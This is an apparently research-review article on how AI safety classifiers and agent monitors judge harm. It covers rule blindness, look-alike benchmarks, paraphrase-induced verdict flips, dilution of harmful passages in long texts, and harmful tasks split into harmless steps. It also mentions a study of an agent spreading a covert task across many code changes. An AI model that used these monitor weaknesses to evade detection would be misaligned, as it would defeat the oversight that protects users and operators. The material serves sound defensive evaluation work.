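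Wang and colleagues trained a detector, also called ConsisGuard, to reduce the problem. They gave a larger model the policy, a case and the correct verdict, and had it write reasons for that verdict. They kept only the examples with high consistency scores and trained a smaller model on them. They then identified the parts of the network most involved in writing reasons and in giving verdicts, and trained the model to keep the activity in these parts close to its pattern on highly consistent examples.

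Compared with an untrained general model, the version with 7 billion parameters raised the consistency score on harmful-prompt detection from 8.02 to 9.39 and average F1 over five benchmarks from 69.9% to 81.6%. On harmful-response detection, it raised consistency from 8.42 to 9.41 and F1 from 68.1% to 81.7%. GuardReasoner, an earlier detector that also writes out its reasons, had already reached F1 scores of 80.8% on prompts and 81.2% on responses.

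A detector can justify a wrong verdict well, so higher consistency did not always come with higher accuracy. When Wang and colleagues replaced their own second step with a standard method of training on preferred answers, consistency on prompts rose from 9.36 to 9.65, but F1 fell from 81.6% to 80.7%. Differences of a few tenths in the consistency score may mean little, since the untrained model scores 8.02 in one of their comparisons and 8.39 in another.

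The score measures whether the written reasons support the verdict, not whether they produced it. The training may encourage justification after the fact, because the larger model had the verdict before it wrote the reasons. OpenAI did not directly optimize gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning during training, and warns that the reasoning can include invented content, such as language that does not reflect the policy the model is supposed to apply. An owner who uses the reasons as an audit record should check them against the policy.

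### The same case under the opposite rule

A more direct test of whether a detector uses the policy is to change the policy and keep the case the same. If a rule that prohibited the case now permits it, the verdict should change. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* applied this test to Latent Policy Guard, a detector with 4 billion parameters that accepts a custom policy. The detector correctly cited the position of the relevant clause 91–95% of the time, but replacing that clause with its permissive counterpart changed the verdict in only 7.1% of cases.

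The researchers call this rule blindness, and they built a benchmark to exclude other explanations. Each item combines two rules with two scenarios. For example, one rule requires a company to delete data within 90 days, and the other requires it to keep data longer than that. In one scenario the company keeps the data for 400 days, and in the other it deletes the data after 30.

| | Kept for 400 days | Deleted after 30 days |
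|---|---|---|
| Delete within 90 days | Violation | Compliant |
| Keep for more than 90 days | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule and each scenario appears once with each label, so neither alone predicts the label. A detector that responded only to how suspicious the scenario sounded would get two of the four right. Random guessing gets all four right 6.25% of the time.

Latent Policy Guard got all four right in 1.0% of items. A general language model that had to answer with a single token never did. When the same model could reason step by step, it got all four right in 74.4% of a sample of about 40 items (plausible range 59–85%), and its AUROC rose from 0.507 to 0.849. This is good evidence that written reasoning can make a detector sensitive to the rule. However, the labels depended on comparing numbers, which is easier to reason through than deciding whether a destination counts as "outside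 the company".

A detector can have a written policy in its prompt and still not reason from it. If its verdict stays the same when the rule is reversed, the detector is probably judging cases by their resemblance to violations from its training, which is much closer to exemplar matching.

### Training on edited policies

One remedy is to train the detector on cases whose correct label depends on the policy. In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) at Ant Group did this for a detector that judges both text and images. They widened or narrowed the scope of existing rules, added exemptions, or changed how much evidence of intent a rule required, then relabelled the same content under each edited version. A detector that had memorized which content is usually harmful would get many of these examples wrong.

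SingGuard also learned to write out its reasoning one rule at a time, marking each rule as broken, not broken or not applicable before giving an overall verdict. Bai and colleagues noticed that the model tended to keep its quick first judgment and use the reasoning only to defend it. During reinforcement learning, they therefore excluded the first token of the answer from the update and rewarded the final verdict, so that the reasoning could correct a wrong first judgment.

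They tested the detector on 2,000 examples, divided equally among four kinds of policy change. The table compares the detector's accuracy, in percent, with that of Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model.

| Usual label | Label under the new policy | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, direct answer | SingGuard, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | 52.4 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Harmless | Harmless | 94.4 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
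| Harmful | Harmless | 73.8 | 68.0 | 72.2 |
| Harmless | Harmful | 38.0 | 54.2 | 57.0 |
| Average | | 64.65 | 71.95 | 74.15 |

The whole improvement came from cases that were harmful under the new policy. Recall on these cases rose from 45% to 66%, while the false-positive rate on the others rose from 16% to 18%. SingGuard with reasoning was no better than the general model at allowing things that the policy had newly permitted. It also missed 43% of violations when the policy banned something usually harmless. This matters for agents because most company rules forbid actions that would be harmless elsewhere, such as emailing a file.

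SingGuard achieved most of its gain over Qwen3-VL-8B when answering directly, and written reasoning added 2.2 percentage points. By contrast, reasoning had a large effect on the crossed rules. Training on edited policies may have reduced SingGuard's need to work through each one.

*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding et al., 2026) applies the same idea to agents. Its detector judges a record of the user's request, the agent's tool calls and their results against a policy of 1 to 100 rules. Some training examples change only the policy, while others change only a recorded fact, such as whether the user had authorization or whether the agent carried out the action or refused. The verdict can depend on a rule's exact wording. For example, a failed attempt to delete a file breaks a rule against trying to delete it, but not a rule against deleting it.

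The 4-billion-parameter version of AdaGuard correctly labelled 89.3% of its developers' test cases as violations or not, compared with 64.1% for DynaGuard-8B, an earlier detector that takes custom policies. On DynaBench, which DynaGuard's developers introduced, DynaGuard-8B scored 80.1% and AdaGuard 71.8%. Each detector did better on the test from its own developers, so neither result shows how well it would follow a policy written by someone else. DynaBench is also a weak test of rule-following, because *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* reports that a model that only counted words and never received the policy reached an AUROC of 0.982 on it.

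## Different words for the same aim, and the same words for different aims

A detector that works by similarity has to give the reworded theft the same label as the stored one, and the look-alike the opposite label. These goals conflict because an embedding that places paraphrases close together usually places look-alikes close together too. Training on matched harmful and harmless requests reduces the conflict. Two recent guards compare a harmless reading of each prompt with a harmful one. They wrongly flag only 4–5% of the harmless prompts in the best-known look-alike test, but that test is easier than the office example.

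### Why lowering the threshold does not help

"Customer list" and "client contacts" appear in similar contexts, so an embedding model gives them similar vectors, and a paraphrase that swaps one for the other stays near the original. But "personal email" and "shared archive" also appear in similar contexts, as places where office workers put files. The model is unlikely to place them far apart, because the difference matters only to someone who cares where the data goes.

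The way a model combines words can add to the problem. Ahmed and colleagues describe their embedding as the average of the lists of numbers for all the tokens in a prompt. The office look-alike keeps ten of the stored request's 13 words, so most of the lists being averaged are nearly the same, though not identical, because the model adjusts each token's numbers to its context. The reworded theft shares only "the", "to", "my" and "before" with the stored request, so everything else has to match by meaning.

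Suppose a detector flags any request whose similarity to the stored theft is above a threshold. The scores in this example are invented. Four rewordings of the theft score 0.93, 0.86, 0.80 and 0.71, and four look-alikes score 0.96, 0.90, 0.83 and 0.68.

| Threshold | Rewordings flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.85 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
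| 0.65 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Each step that catches another rewording also flags another look-alike. A rewording scores higher than a look-alike in 7 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.44, slightly worse than guessing.

If the test also includes 96 ordinary harmless requests, about meeting times and lunch orders, that all score below 0.5, the same detector's AUROC rises to 0.98. At a threshold of 0.65, it has a recall of 100% and a false-positive rate of 4%. Those would be excellent results in a published evaluation, but the detector still can't distinguish a request to steal the list from a request to archive it.

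Ahmed and colleagues' evaluation may have this problem. They conclude that their embeddings capture intent because the classifiers rarely flagged sensitive but legitimate questions, such as those about medical issues or historical violence. But they took these questions from AlpacaEval and did not match them to the harmful prompts in topic or wording. A classifier that recognized only topics could also have left most of them unflagged.

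### Keeping the topic and changing the aim

Nawal and colleagues had the same problem, because their neutralized requests lacked the harmful topic. Even the classifier that used only short character sequences reached an AUROC of 0.97–0.98, since a few letters from a drug's name could be enough to distinguish a harmful request from a neutralized one.

They therefore had GPT-4o rewrite all 296 harmful requests as harmless ones on the same topic, with a protective, educational, fact-checking or counter-messaging goal. Six of the seven models called the web tool on at least 99.7% of the harmless versions, although they had held back from calling it on 10–56% of the harmful originals.

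The hidden-state probes, by contrast, flagged nearly all of them. With false positives limited to 5%, the probes caught only 19–86% of the harmful requests that agents had acted on, depending on the agent's model. After retraining with the look-alikes, the probes caught 98.7–100% and the character-sequence classifier caught 98.4–99.4%.

Surprisingly, character sequences were enough. GPT-4o wrote every look-alike to serve one of a few kinds of harmless goal, and requests to warn, teach or check facts use distinctive words. Both classifiers may have learned those words. If so, they recognize a stated purpose, which may differ from the requester's actual one.

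Nawal and colleagues say their results do not show that the classifiers are ready for use, because a language model wrote the harmless cases, the requests follow fixed templates, and each classifier works for only one agent model. In another part of the study, which varied the topic and the requested operation, they call for minimal pairs written by people. The retrained classifiers also need to be tested on such pairs.

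Other benchmarks make it easy to score well without recognizing intent. Wang and colleagues found that classifiers using only counts of words and short phrases reached 84–100% accuracy on the tests where hidden-state probes exceeded 98%. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets, six of which contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A prompt's source therefore often reveals its label, and a separate classifier identified the source 96.6% of the time.

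Fomin measured the effect by leaving one whole dataset out of training and testing on it. For one model, the AUROC of a hidden-state probe fell from 0.996 to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Some of this drop may be due to attacks that were new to the probe, rather than to the probe's reliance on recognizing sources.

### Training a different kind of similarity

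A builder can also change which texts a detector treats as similar. Contrastive training adjusts a network to move the embeddings of chosen pairs of texts closer together and those of other pairs further apart. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) use it in *UNIGUARD* to make a detector treat the same case alike in different formats. A plan to leak protected data, for example, might appear as a user's prompt, a conversation or a tool call in an agent's log. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model produce versions in other formats, for a total of 8,482 texts.

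For a text i and a partner p that has the same underlying case and the same label, the contrastive loss is

loss = −log( exp(sim(i, p) / τ) / Σₐ exp(sim(i, a) / τ) )

Here sim is the cosine, and the sum runs over the texts that the program compares with i, including p. The fraction has the same form as the choice probability in the generalized context model, with 1/τ in place of the sensitivity c. Pham and colleagues set τ to 0.07, so small differences in similarity change the fraction substantially.

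In the made-up embeddings from earlier, the stored theft has a similarity of 0.80 to its rewording and 0.96 to the look-alike. If those are the only two texts in the comparison, the fraction is 0.09 and the loss is 2.4. Training changes the network to reduce the loss. If it changes the similarities to 0.90 and 0.60, the fraction rises to 0.99 and the loss falls to 0.01. In the generalized context model, attention can only reweight the features a researcher supplies, whereas contrastive training changes the features themselves.

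UniGuard trains on pairs of texts in different formats rather than on paraphrases. But its loss also pushes apart texts from the same case that have opposite labels. The agent logs are almost evenly divided between harmful and harmless, so some of the texts it separates are probably very similar.

Pham and colleagues checked how training had changed the embeddings by finding each text's nearest neighbour. The neighbour came from the same case 3% of the time in the original model, 18% after training without the contrastive loss, and 43% in UniGuard. This measure may understate how useful the new embeddings would be to a detector like kNNGuard, whose nearest-neighbour vote depends on neighbours having the right label, even if they come from other cases.

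They then tested UniGuard as a detector on three benchmarks whose formats or policies were new to it. ATBench consists of long agent logs, PolicyGuardBench adds a written policy to each log, and DynaBench pairs interactions with custom policies. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Training | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Labelled examples in the new formats | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 |
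| Full UniGuard | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

F1 rose by 45 points on average, and 32 of those points came from ordinary training on labelled examples. UniGuard also has a third part, which adjusts the detector's confidence. Removing the contrastive loss while keeping this part lowered F1 by 20.5 points. Without the confidence part, the contrastive loss raised F1 by 13.5 points, which is probably a fairer estimate of its separate effect.

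The final scores are still modest. If half the cases in a benchmark are harmful, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 67%, so F1 alone doesn't show how well UniGuard separates harmful cases from harmless ones. On standard tests of prompts and responses, its F1 averaged 0.35 points lower than the original model's.

In a comparison that bears on the older dispute about prototypes, Pham and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with one that uses a single prototype for each class, and average F1 fell from 68.7% to 49.6%. With a prototype for each case, average F1 was 65.6%. One would expect this pattern if harmful requests form one of Barsalou's goal-based categories, which no average represents well.

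UniGuard's benchmarks don't test look-alikes separately or measure the effect of rewording. The results show that training can bring different forms of one case closer together, but they don't show how well the detector would handle the office requests.

### How often rewording changes a verdict

Researchers usually measure stability under rewording by the flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes. As *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) points out, this measure ignores the correct label, so a flip may correct a mistake. A detector that allows everything has a flip rate of zero. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) reports a similar result for language models judging what an automatic checker for agents could verify. GPT-4o's answers were nearly stable under paraphrase, largely because it gave the same answer to almost everything.

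Hidden-state probes can be very sensitive to phrasing. Wang and colleagues produced harmless requests phrased like harmful ones, such as the question about making bread. In six combinations of model and dataset, the probes classified 21–37% of these correctly. GPT-4o then reworded the requests while keeping their harmless meaning, and accuracy rose to 83–100%. At least 58% of the verdicts must have changed in every combination. The rewording deliberately removed the phrasing that misled the probes, so ordinary paraphrases would probably change fewer verdicts.

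Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six guard models, which are language models trained as safety classifiers. They reworded chatbots' responses rather than users' requests, and counted a flip if at least one rewording changed the label. Flips occurred in at most 0.8% of cases when a guard had confidently labeled the original response safe, but in 36–75% when it had confidently labeled the response unsafe. Rewording therefore tended to change labels in the more dangerous direction, from unsafe to safe.

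The higher figures probably overstate the problem. If a response had ten paraphrases and each had an independent 5% chance of changing the label, about 40% of responses would count as flips. Several rates are round numbers such as 50% and 75%, which suggests that few responses fell into the unsafe group. The same small model wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the original meaning, so some flips may be correct because the meaning changed.

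Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard to give all versions of a response a similar score. The average flip rate fell from 28–51% to 7–25%. This average weights confidently safe, confidently unsafe and ambiguous responses equally, however many there are of each. Training towards the mean score often gave the fewest flips, but it did so by pushing scores towards "safe", and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell. A more cautious target reduced flips and raised accuracy for five of the six guards.

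The improvement did not fully carry over to writing styles absent from training. For responses that Llama Guard 3 had confidently judged safe, the flip rate in these styles rose from 6.5% before training to 10.0% after. For Granite Guardian, it rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. But flips became rarer among responses that the two guards had confidently judged unsafe.

Evidence on models that reason from rules is more indirect. *SecJev* (2026) tests models that answer security questions from supplied evidence and rules. It reworded 1,400 questions without changing the evidence or rules, and the answers stayed the same 95–98% of the time. Between 15 and 38 correct answers became wrong, depending on the model's size. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave five leading models ten moral scenarios in two wordings each. Every model kept its verdict on nine or ten of them, with or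 without step-by-step reasoning. Ten pairs are too few to show whether reasoning made any difference.

Nobody appears to have given the same reworded requests to a nearest-neighbour detector and a policy-reasoning detector, so these rates don't show which is steadier. Rules may have some advantage. A policy-reasoning detector interprets words like "client contacts" with the same kind of learned associations that an embedding contains, but it compares one part of the request with one condition at a time. Once the look-alike doesn't meet the condition about destination, the ten words it shares with the theft can't make up for that. The advantage disappears if the detector only matches the rule's words, as GPT-5.5 often did on SafePyramid.

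### What look-alike tests measure

XSTest is the most widely used look-alike benchmark. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), it pairs unsafe prompts with safe ones that contain alarming words, such as one about how to "kill" a computer process. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that XSTest has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts.

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) presents Arbiter, a guard that writes out the strongest harmless reading of a prompt and the strongest harmful one, then decides which the prompt supports better. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LR-Guard, a faster version trained to make the same comparison in its hidden states without writing it out. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a guard for Indian languages. The table shows the guards'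 results on XSTest beside those of two Llama Guard models and Wang and colleagues' probes.

| Detector | Safe prompts flagged | Unsafe prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' probes | 40–80% | Not reported |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 3.2% | 20.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 6.8% | 22.5% |
| IndicGuard | 0% | About 41% |
| Arbiter | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| LR-Guard | 4.0% | 4.5% |

(The rates of safe prompts flagged by Llama Guard follow from its precision and recall, assuming the full set of 450 prompts.)

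IndicGuard flags none of the safe prompts, but this means little because it misses two in five of the unsafe ones. Llama Guard 3 also flags fewer safe prompts than Arbiter, but it misses nearly seven times as many unsafe ones. Arbiter and LR-Guard do well on both safe and unsafe prompts, and they differ by only two false alarms and three misses. LR-Guard runs about 19 times as fast as Arbiter when it handles one prompt at a time, so considering both readings may matter more than writing them out. Neither guard receives a detailed policy with each prompt, so their success is stronger evidence for reasoning about a request's meaning than for reasoning from rules.

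A test made only of ordinary prompts would miss many of these errors. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) examines two defences under which a chatbot refused fewer than 1% of harmless questions about science, mathematics and programming. On XSTest, the same defences raised the chatbot's refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points.

XSTest is limited too, because many of its safe prompts depend on a word with two meanings. *PatchBench* (2026) distinguishes refusals caused by harmful words from refusals caused by a request that keeps the form of a harmful one without the harmful intent. One method it tests on a Llama model rarely made the first mistake but often made the second. A good XSTest score is therefore weak evidence that a model will correctly handle requests like the office look-alike, which shares both words and form with the theft and uses every word in its ordinary sense.

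Newer tests and training sets match harmful and harmless requests more closely. *Safety for Whom?* uses held-out pairs with 1,539 prompts on each side and reports separate refusal rates for the two sides. *HaloGuard 1.0* trains on a harmless counterpart for every harmful subcategory. It reports that its smaller model wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones. Those are averages over seven general benchmarks, so they don't show how much the matched pairs helped with look-alikes.

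For agents, the AgentHarm benchmark supplies harmless counterparts to its harmful tasks. *Membrane* (2026) uses such counterparts to build a memory of past attacks. Each entry describes a harmful request and the conditions under which a similar request would be safe. The program infers those conditions from the harmless counterpart. An entry for the office theft could record that copying the list to a company archive is fine. This does more than store the archive request as another exemplar, because the entry specifies which difference matters, as a rule would. The detector would still fail on pairs that differ only in permission unless it also had information about who was asking.

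## Harm made of harmless parts

A harmful task can consist of steps that are each harmless. For example, the office agent might get three separate requests: to export the customer list, to compress it, and to mail the file to an outside address. A detector that scores each step separately can miss the theft no matter how it combines the scores. Detectors that read an agent's whole history catch more of these tasks, but guard models miss harmful passages more often when the surrounding text is longer.

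### Pet fish and brown apples

Combined concepts raise the same problem in psychology. In 1981 Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith pointed out that a guppy is a better example of a pet fish than of a pet or of a fish. Most prototype theorists at the time relied on fuzzy-set theory, in which an object belongs to a concept to some degree between 0 and 1. For a combination of two concepts, the theory takes the lower degree. If a guppy scores 0.3 as a fish and 0.7 as a pet, it scores only 0.3 as a pet fish, which seems far too low.

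This argument rested on Osherson and Smith's own intuitions, so Smith and Osherson (1982), in *Conceptual Combination And Fuzzy Set Theory*, had three groups of 20 people rate pictures of objects on a 10-point scale. One group rated how well each picture fitted an adjective, such as "brown", another how well it fitted a noun, such as "apple", and the third how well it fitted the combination. When the adjective was unusual for the noun, as in "brown apple", matching pictures averaged 6.93 for the adjective, 3.54 for the noun and 8.52 for the combination. The combination's rating was higher than both of the others, so taking the lower, the average or the higher of those two does not predict it.

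Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, blame many of these problems on fuzzy-set theory rather than on prototypes. Similarity can still explain the ratings if people compare the object with a new prototype for the whole combination. Smith, Osherson and colleagues (1988), in *Combining Prototypes*, propose a way to build one. In their model, each attribute of a prototype, such as colour or shape, has a weight and a number of "votes" spread over its possible values. The prototype for "apple" has 25 colour votes for red and 5 for green. Adding "brown" moves all 30 votes to brown and doubles the weight of colour.

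The model scores an object on an attribute by taking the votes that the object and the prototype share, subtracting the votes that only one of them has, and multiplying by the attribute's weight. A brown apple has 30 votes for brown. On colour it scores 0 − 30 − 30 = −60 as an apple and 2 × 30 = 60 as a brown apple. Shape and texture add 6.25 in both cases, so its total rises from −53.75 to 66.25. A red apple's total rises much less, from 21.25 to 66.25. People's ratings also rise more when the adjective is unusual for the noun.

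The model depends on the adjective naming the attribute to change. "Brown" does this, but a request to mail a file doesn't indicate which detail of an earlier export matters. Smith and colleagues also considered building the new prototype from the best examples of the combination, but objected that there was no principled way to choose them. A detector that works from stored examples has the same difficulty when it has no examples of a combination.

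### Sports that are games

In experiments published in 1988, James Hampton tested which things people count as members of a combined category. Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, describes how 36 people judged whether each of 43 activities was a sport and whether it was a game. Four weeks later, they judged which activities were "sports which are games" or "games which are sports". Logically, only activities in both categories should qualify, but people accepted 25% of the games they had said were not sports and 54% of the sports they had said were not games. The opposite mistake, rejecting an activity they had put in both categories, was much rarer, at 11%.

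Hampton explains this by proposing that people pool the features of the two categories. Suppose each category has three features, and an activity needs two of them to belong. The combined category then has six features, and an activity needs four to belong. An activity with three sport features and one game feature therefore counts as a sport that is a game, even though it doesn't count as a game.

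Chater, Lyon and Myers (1990), in *Why Are Conjunctive Categories Overextended?*, objected that Hampton's scale measured membership and typicality together, which could push people towards judging by similarity. But they found the same effect when people judged membership alone. The effect was stronger for combinations of three categories, as if people became more lenient when there were more conditions to meet.

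A detector that adds up suspicious features could make a similar mistake. Suppose a transfer is theft only if it involves both sensitive data and an outside destination. The detector might still flag a transfer of very sensitive data that never leaves the company. Adding up features can also miss those that belong only to the combination. Hampton's participants thought of pet birds as living in cages and talking, but didn't think this of pets or birds in general. Similarly, "compress the file" and "mail the file" don't suggest theft until someone knows what the file contains.

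### What a detector has to remember

Suppose a detector flags any session that scores at least 0.5, and each of the theft's three steps scores 0.2. If the detector uses the highest score or the average, the session scores 0.2 and the theft is allowed. If it instead treats the scores as independent chances of harm, the combined score is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49, just below the threshold. A fourth step with a score of 0.2 would raise the combined score to 0.59, but a harmless session with four such steps would get the same score. This detector would therefore flag most long sessions.

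The generalized context model can detect the theft if its input includes where the mailed file came from. In the earlier example with two features, sensitive data and an outside destination, a request with both scored 0.91. The export has only the first feature and the mailing only the second, so each scores 0.05. If the input shows that the file came from the customer list, the mailing has both features and scores 0.91. A detector that applies a written rule against sending customer data outside needs the same information.

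One way to provide this memory is to embed the whole history as a single list of numbers, but the relevant part may then have very little influence. If the embedding is an average over tokens, a 40-token passage contributes 1% of the embedding of a 4,000-token history. Ronchetti found that kNNGuard's hidden-state score was close to chance on long prompts, which suggests that this problem also occurs in practice. Averaging also loses most of the order of events, such as whether permission came before or after the file was sent. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), which searches for similar agent histories by embedding, reports a bias towards surface form. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) scores whole histories from a model's hidden states, which could capture relations between steps if the model has already computed them.

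A builder could also store whole sequences as exemplars. This preserves the order of the steps, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly with length. With 20 kinds of step, there are 8,000 sequences of three steps and 1.28 billion of seven. The builder can store fewer of them when matching by similarity, because one exemplar can cover close variants. But real sessions also contain unrelated work, which can make two sequences look different even when they contain the same theft.

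*Workerville* (2026) combines stored sequences with a judge model. The program finds the three labelled episodes whose embeddings are closest to the current episode's and gives them to the judge, along with the reasons for their labels. The judge can assess which differences matter, but only for the episodes the search found.

A third option is to keep a running summary that a policy-reasoning detector reads along with each new step. This keeps the text short, but the program has to select what to record before it is clear which details will matter. If the summary includes only that the agent exported a file, the detector has no record that the file contained customer data. Even with a good summary, the detector has to combine several facts and rules, and models did much worse on SafePyramid when rules interacted.

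### Short harmful passages in long texts

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, measured how much guard models miss as texts get longer. They placed harmful and harmless passages from 17 safety benchmarks inside neutral Wikipedia text to make texts of 256 to 32,768 words. The table shows results, in percent, for six of the 15 guard configurations they tested.

| Guard | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 32,768 words | False positives, 256 words | False positives, 32,768 words |
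|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 83.7 | 68.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 22.2 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 88.4 | 44.5 | 18.5 | 10.9 |
| NemotronReasoning-4B | 77.2 | 14.6 | 10.8 | 1.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 66.1 | 14.5 | 7.9 | 1.8 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 0.1 | 16.3 | 43.1 |

Average recall over all 15 fell by 50 percentage points. OpenAI's policy-reasoning detector, gpt-oss-safeguard, lost the least, but reasoning alone probably doesn't explain this. GuardReasoner and NemotronReasoning also reason before they answer, but lost 44 and 63 points. Gpt-oss-safeguard is also the largest model in the table, with 20 billion parameters. WildGuard's sharp drop is partly due to formatting, since 40% of its answers at the longest length were unreadable and counted as wrong.

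Several guards also raised fewer false alarms on long texts, so they were labeling nearly everything as safe. A lower threshold for flagging text might recover some of the lost recall.

Chen and colleagues ran a second test to see whether recall fell because the texts were long or because only a small share of each text was harmful. They filled the whole text with copies of the harmful passage. Recall then fell by 18 points between the shortest and longest texts, compared with 51 points when the filler was harmless. Dilution therefore seems to matter more than length. But the repeated passages also gave the guards many chances to detect the harm, so this test may understate the effect of length.

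Measurements inside six of the guards support this explanation. Attention weights determine how much each token contributes to a language model's next computation. In the longest texts, the total attention on the harmful passage was between a fifth and a third of its level in the shortest texts. When Chen and colleagues hid everything except the harmful passage, recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%.

Dilution also lowers recall when the filler is the kind of text that is common in an agent's history. Average recall for the six guards fell from 68.7% to 27.3% with ordinary chat as filler and from 83.7% to 49.0% with computer code.

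One remedy is to split the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, check each piece and flag the whole text if any piece is harmful. This raised the six guards' average F1 from 64.9% to 82.0%, with a piece size chosen for each text length and no splitting where it didn't help. Another method, which needs less computation, sharpens the attention of the parts of the network that best pick out harmful passages. It raised the average from 64.9% to 76.4%.

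Splitting the text works when one piece contains all the evidence, as in LongGuard's harmful passages. It doesn't help with the office theft, because the whole text is judged by its highest-scoring piece, and three pieces that each score 0.2 still pass. False alarms can also add up. A harmless text of 32,768 words has 64 pieces of 512 words, and if each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the detector would flag 47% of such texts.

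### Monitors that read an agent's history

Researchers often call a detector that follows an agent through a session a monitor. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on 582 harmful tasks that a user had split into ordinary-looking requests, and on 583 harmless tasks. A language model played the agent and wrote the results of its tool calls. The table shows four monitors that use the same model, each with a threshold set to flag at most 10% of harmless sessions.

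| What the monitor reads and judges | Recall (%) | First flag at the right time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | 78.4 | 33.4 |
| The full history, judging all the tasks together | 95.6 | 16.6 |
| The full history, judging the agent's latest action | 94.3 | 43.3 |
| Quotations that a model picks from the history | 93.2 | 49.5 |

A monitor with only the latest message missed 22% of tasks made of harmless parts, and reading the full history cut that to about 5%. In many of these sessions, though, the agent did something clearly harmful several requests before the last one. The benchmark is therefore easier than the office theft, and a monitor that reads one step at a time would probably do worse on tasks whose steps are all harmless.

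A false-positive rate of 10% is also high for an agent in daily use, because nearly all the alarms will be false if harmful sessions are rare.

The last column shows how often the first flag came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the action that completed the task. Most badly timed flags came too early, often during preparation, which is a problem because the same preparation can be part of legitimate work. Pramod and colleagues also tested sessions in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of these sessions, so their flags depended partly on the request rather than on what the agent did.

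The instructions a monitor receives can matter as much as the information it has. On a separate set of sessions, in which the agent read instructions an attacker had planted, the monitor told to judge all the tasks together had an AUROC of 0.52. The monitor told to judge the latest action had the same history and reached 0.985.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) found a similar effect with faults rather than harm. Some of the faults inserted into a customer-support agent's work left its final reply unchanged. A judge model that received only the request and the reply flagged 34–76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it couldn't have detected them, because it would have received the same text if the agent had made no mistake. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every such fault and none of 100 faultless runs. When given all the steps but told to judge only the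 reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and faultless runs fell from 100 to 69 percentage points.

Giving a judge model more history doesn't always help. *StepShield* (2026) tested one on agents that go wrong by themselves, using a measure that rewards early intervention. The judge scored 0.52 with only the current step, 0.59 with the last five steps and 0.55 with the whole history. Reading the whole history instead of five steps also raised the delay from 510 to 850 milliseconds. But a short window would miss the theft if the export happened in the morning and the mailing in the afternoon.

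Computation grows quickly if the monitor rereads the whole session so far at each message. For a session of 70 messages with 100 tokens each, reading each message once takes 7,000 tokens, while rereading the history every time takes 248,500. Doubling the number of messages roughly quadruples the second figure. Using a small model can limit the computation. In Pramod and colleagues' tests on split tasks, full-history monitors kept an AUROC of at least 0.90 even with a 2-billion-parameter model.

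A running record would avoid the rereading. Of the monitors in the table, the one that worked from quotations came closest to this and had the best timing, but it still searched the full history at every step. Pramod and colleagues also cite a study by Josh Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a covert task over many code changes. Monitors that only had more history missed it, and only one that tracked growing suspicion caught it.

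Individual actions can be especially uninformative when an agent operates a computer directly. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) describes a covert file transfer that a monitor classified as harmless from the low-level actions alone, and as malicious when given the task instruction and the agent's written reasoning. Judging whole sessions and judging single steps are partly separate skills, however. In *StepGuard* (2026), training a 4-billion-parameter model to judge whole sessions raised its F1 on sessions but lowered it on single steps.

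### Testing the combination

Nobody appears to have compared a nearest-neighbour detector with a reasoning monitor on the same accumulated actions. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 set-ups, all prompted language models or guard models. Some prompts included eight worked examples, but none of the monitors searched a bank for similar cases.

A fair comparison would need sessions that keep the same parts and change only how they combine. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) presents a test like this for household robots. For example, watering a plant is normally safe, but not when a power strip is directly below it. Matched cases change only the action or remove only the power strip. The largest open model tested, with 235 billion parameters, correctly judged whether there was a risk in only 49.5% of 329 cases. The test covers one action at a time, but the same design could work for a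 sequence.

For the office agent, a tester could write four sessions in which the agent exports either the customer list or a public price list, then mails it either to a colleague or to an outside address. Only mailing the customer list outside is harmful. A detector that uses the highest step score must get at least one session wrong, because the step that makes it flag the theft also appears in a harmless session. A detector that adds the step scores could get all four right, but it would also flag a fifth session, in which the agent exports the customer list for the company archive and then mails the price list to a client. To allow that session, the detector has to keep track of which file the agent mailed.

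## The same request in different circumstances

Two employees can send the office agent the same request, "Copy the customer list to my personal email before I leave on Friday." One may be stealing the list, while the other has a contract that lets them keep it. No detector can tell these cases apart from the words alone. Detectors that also receive accurate information about permission can do much better.

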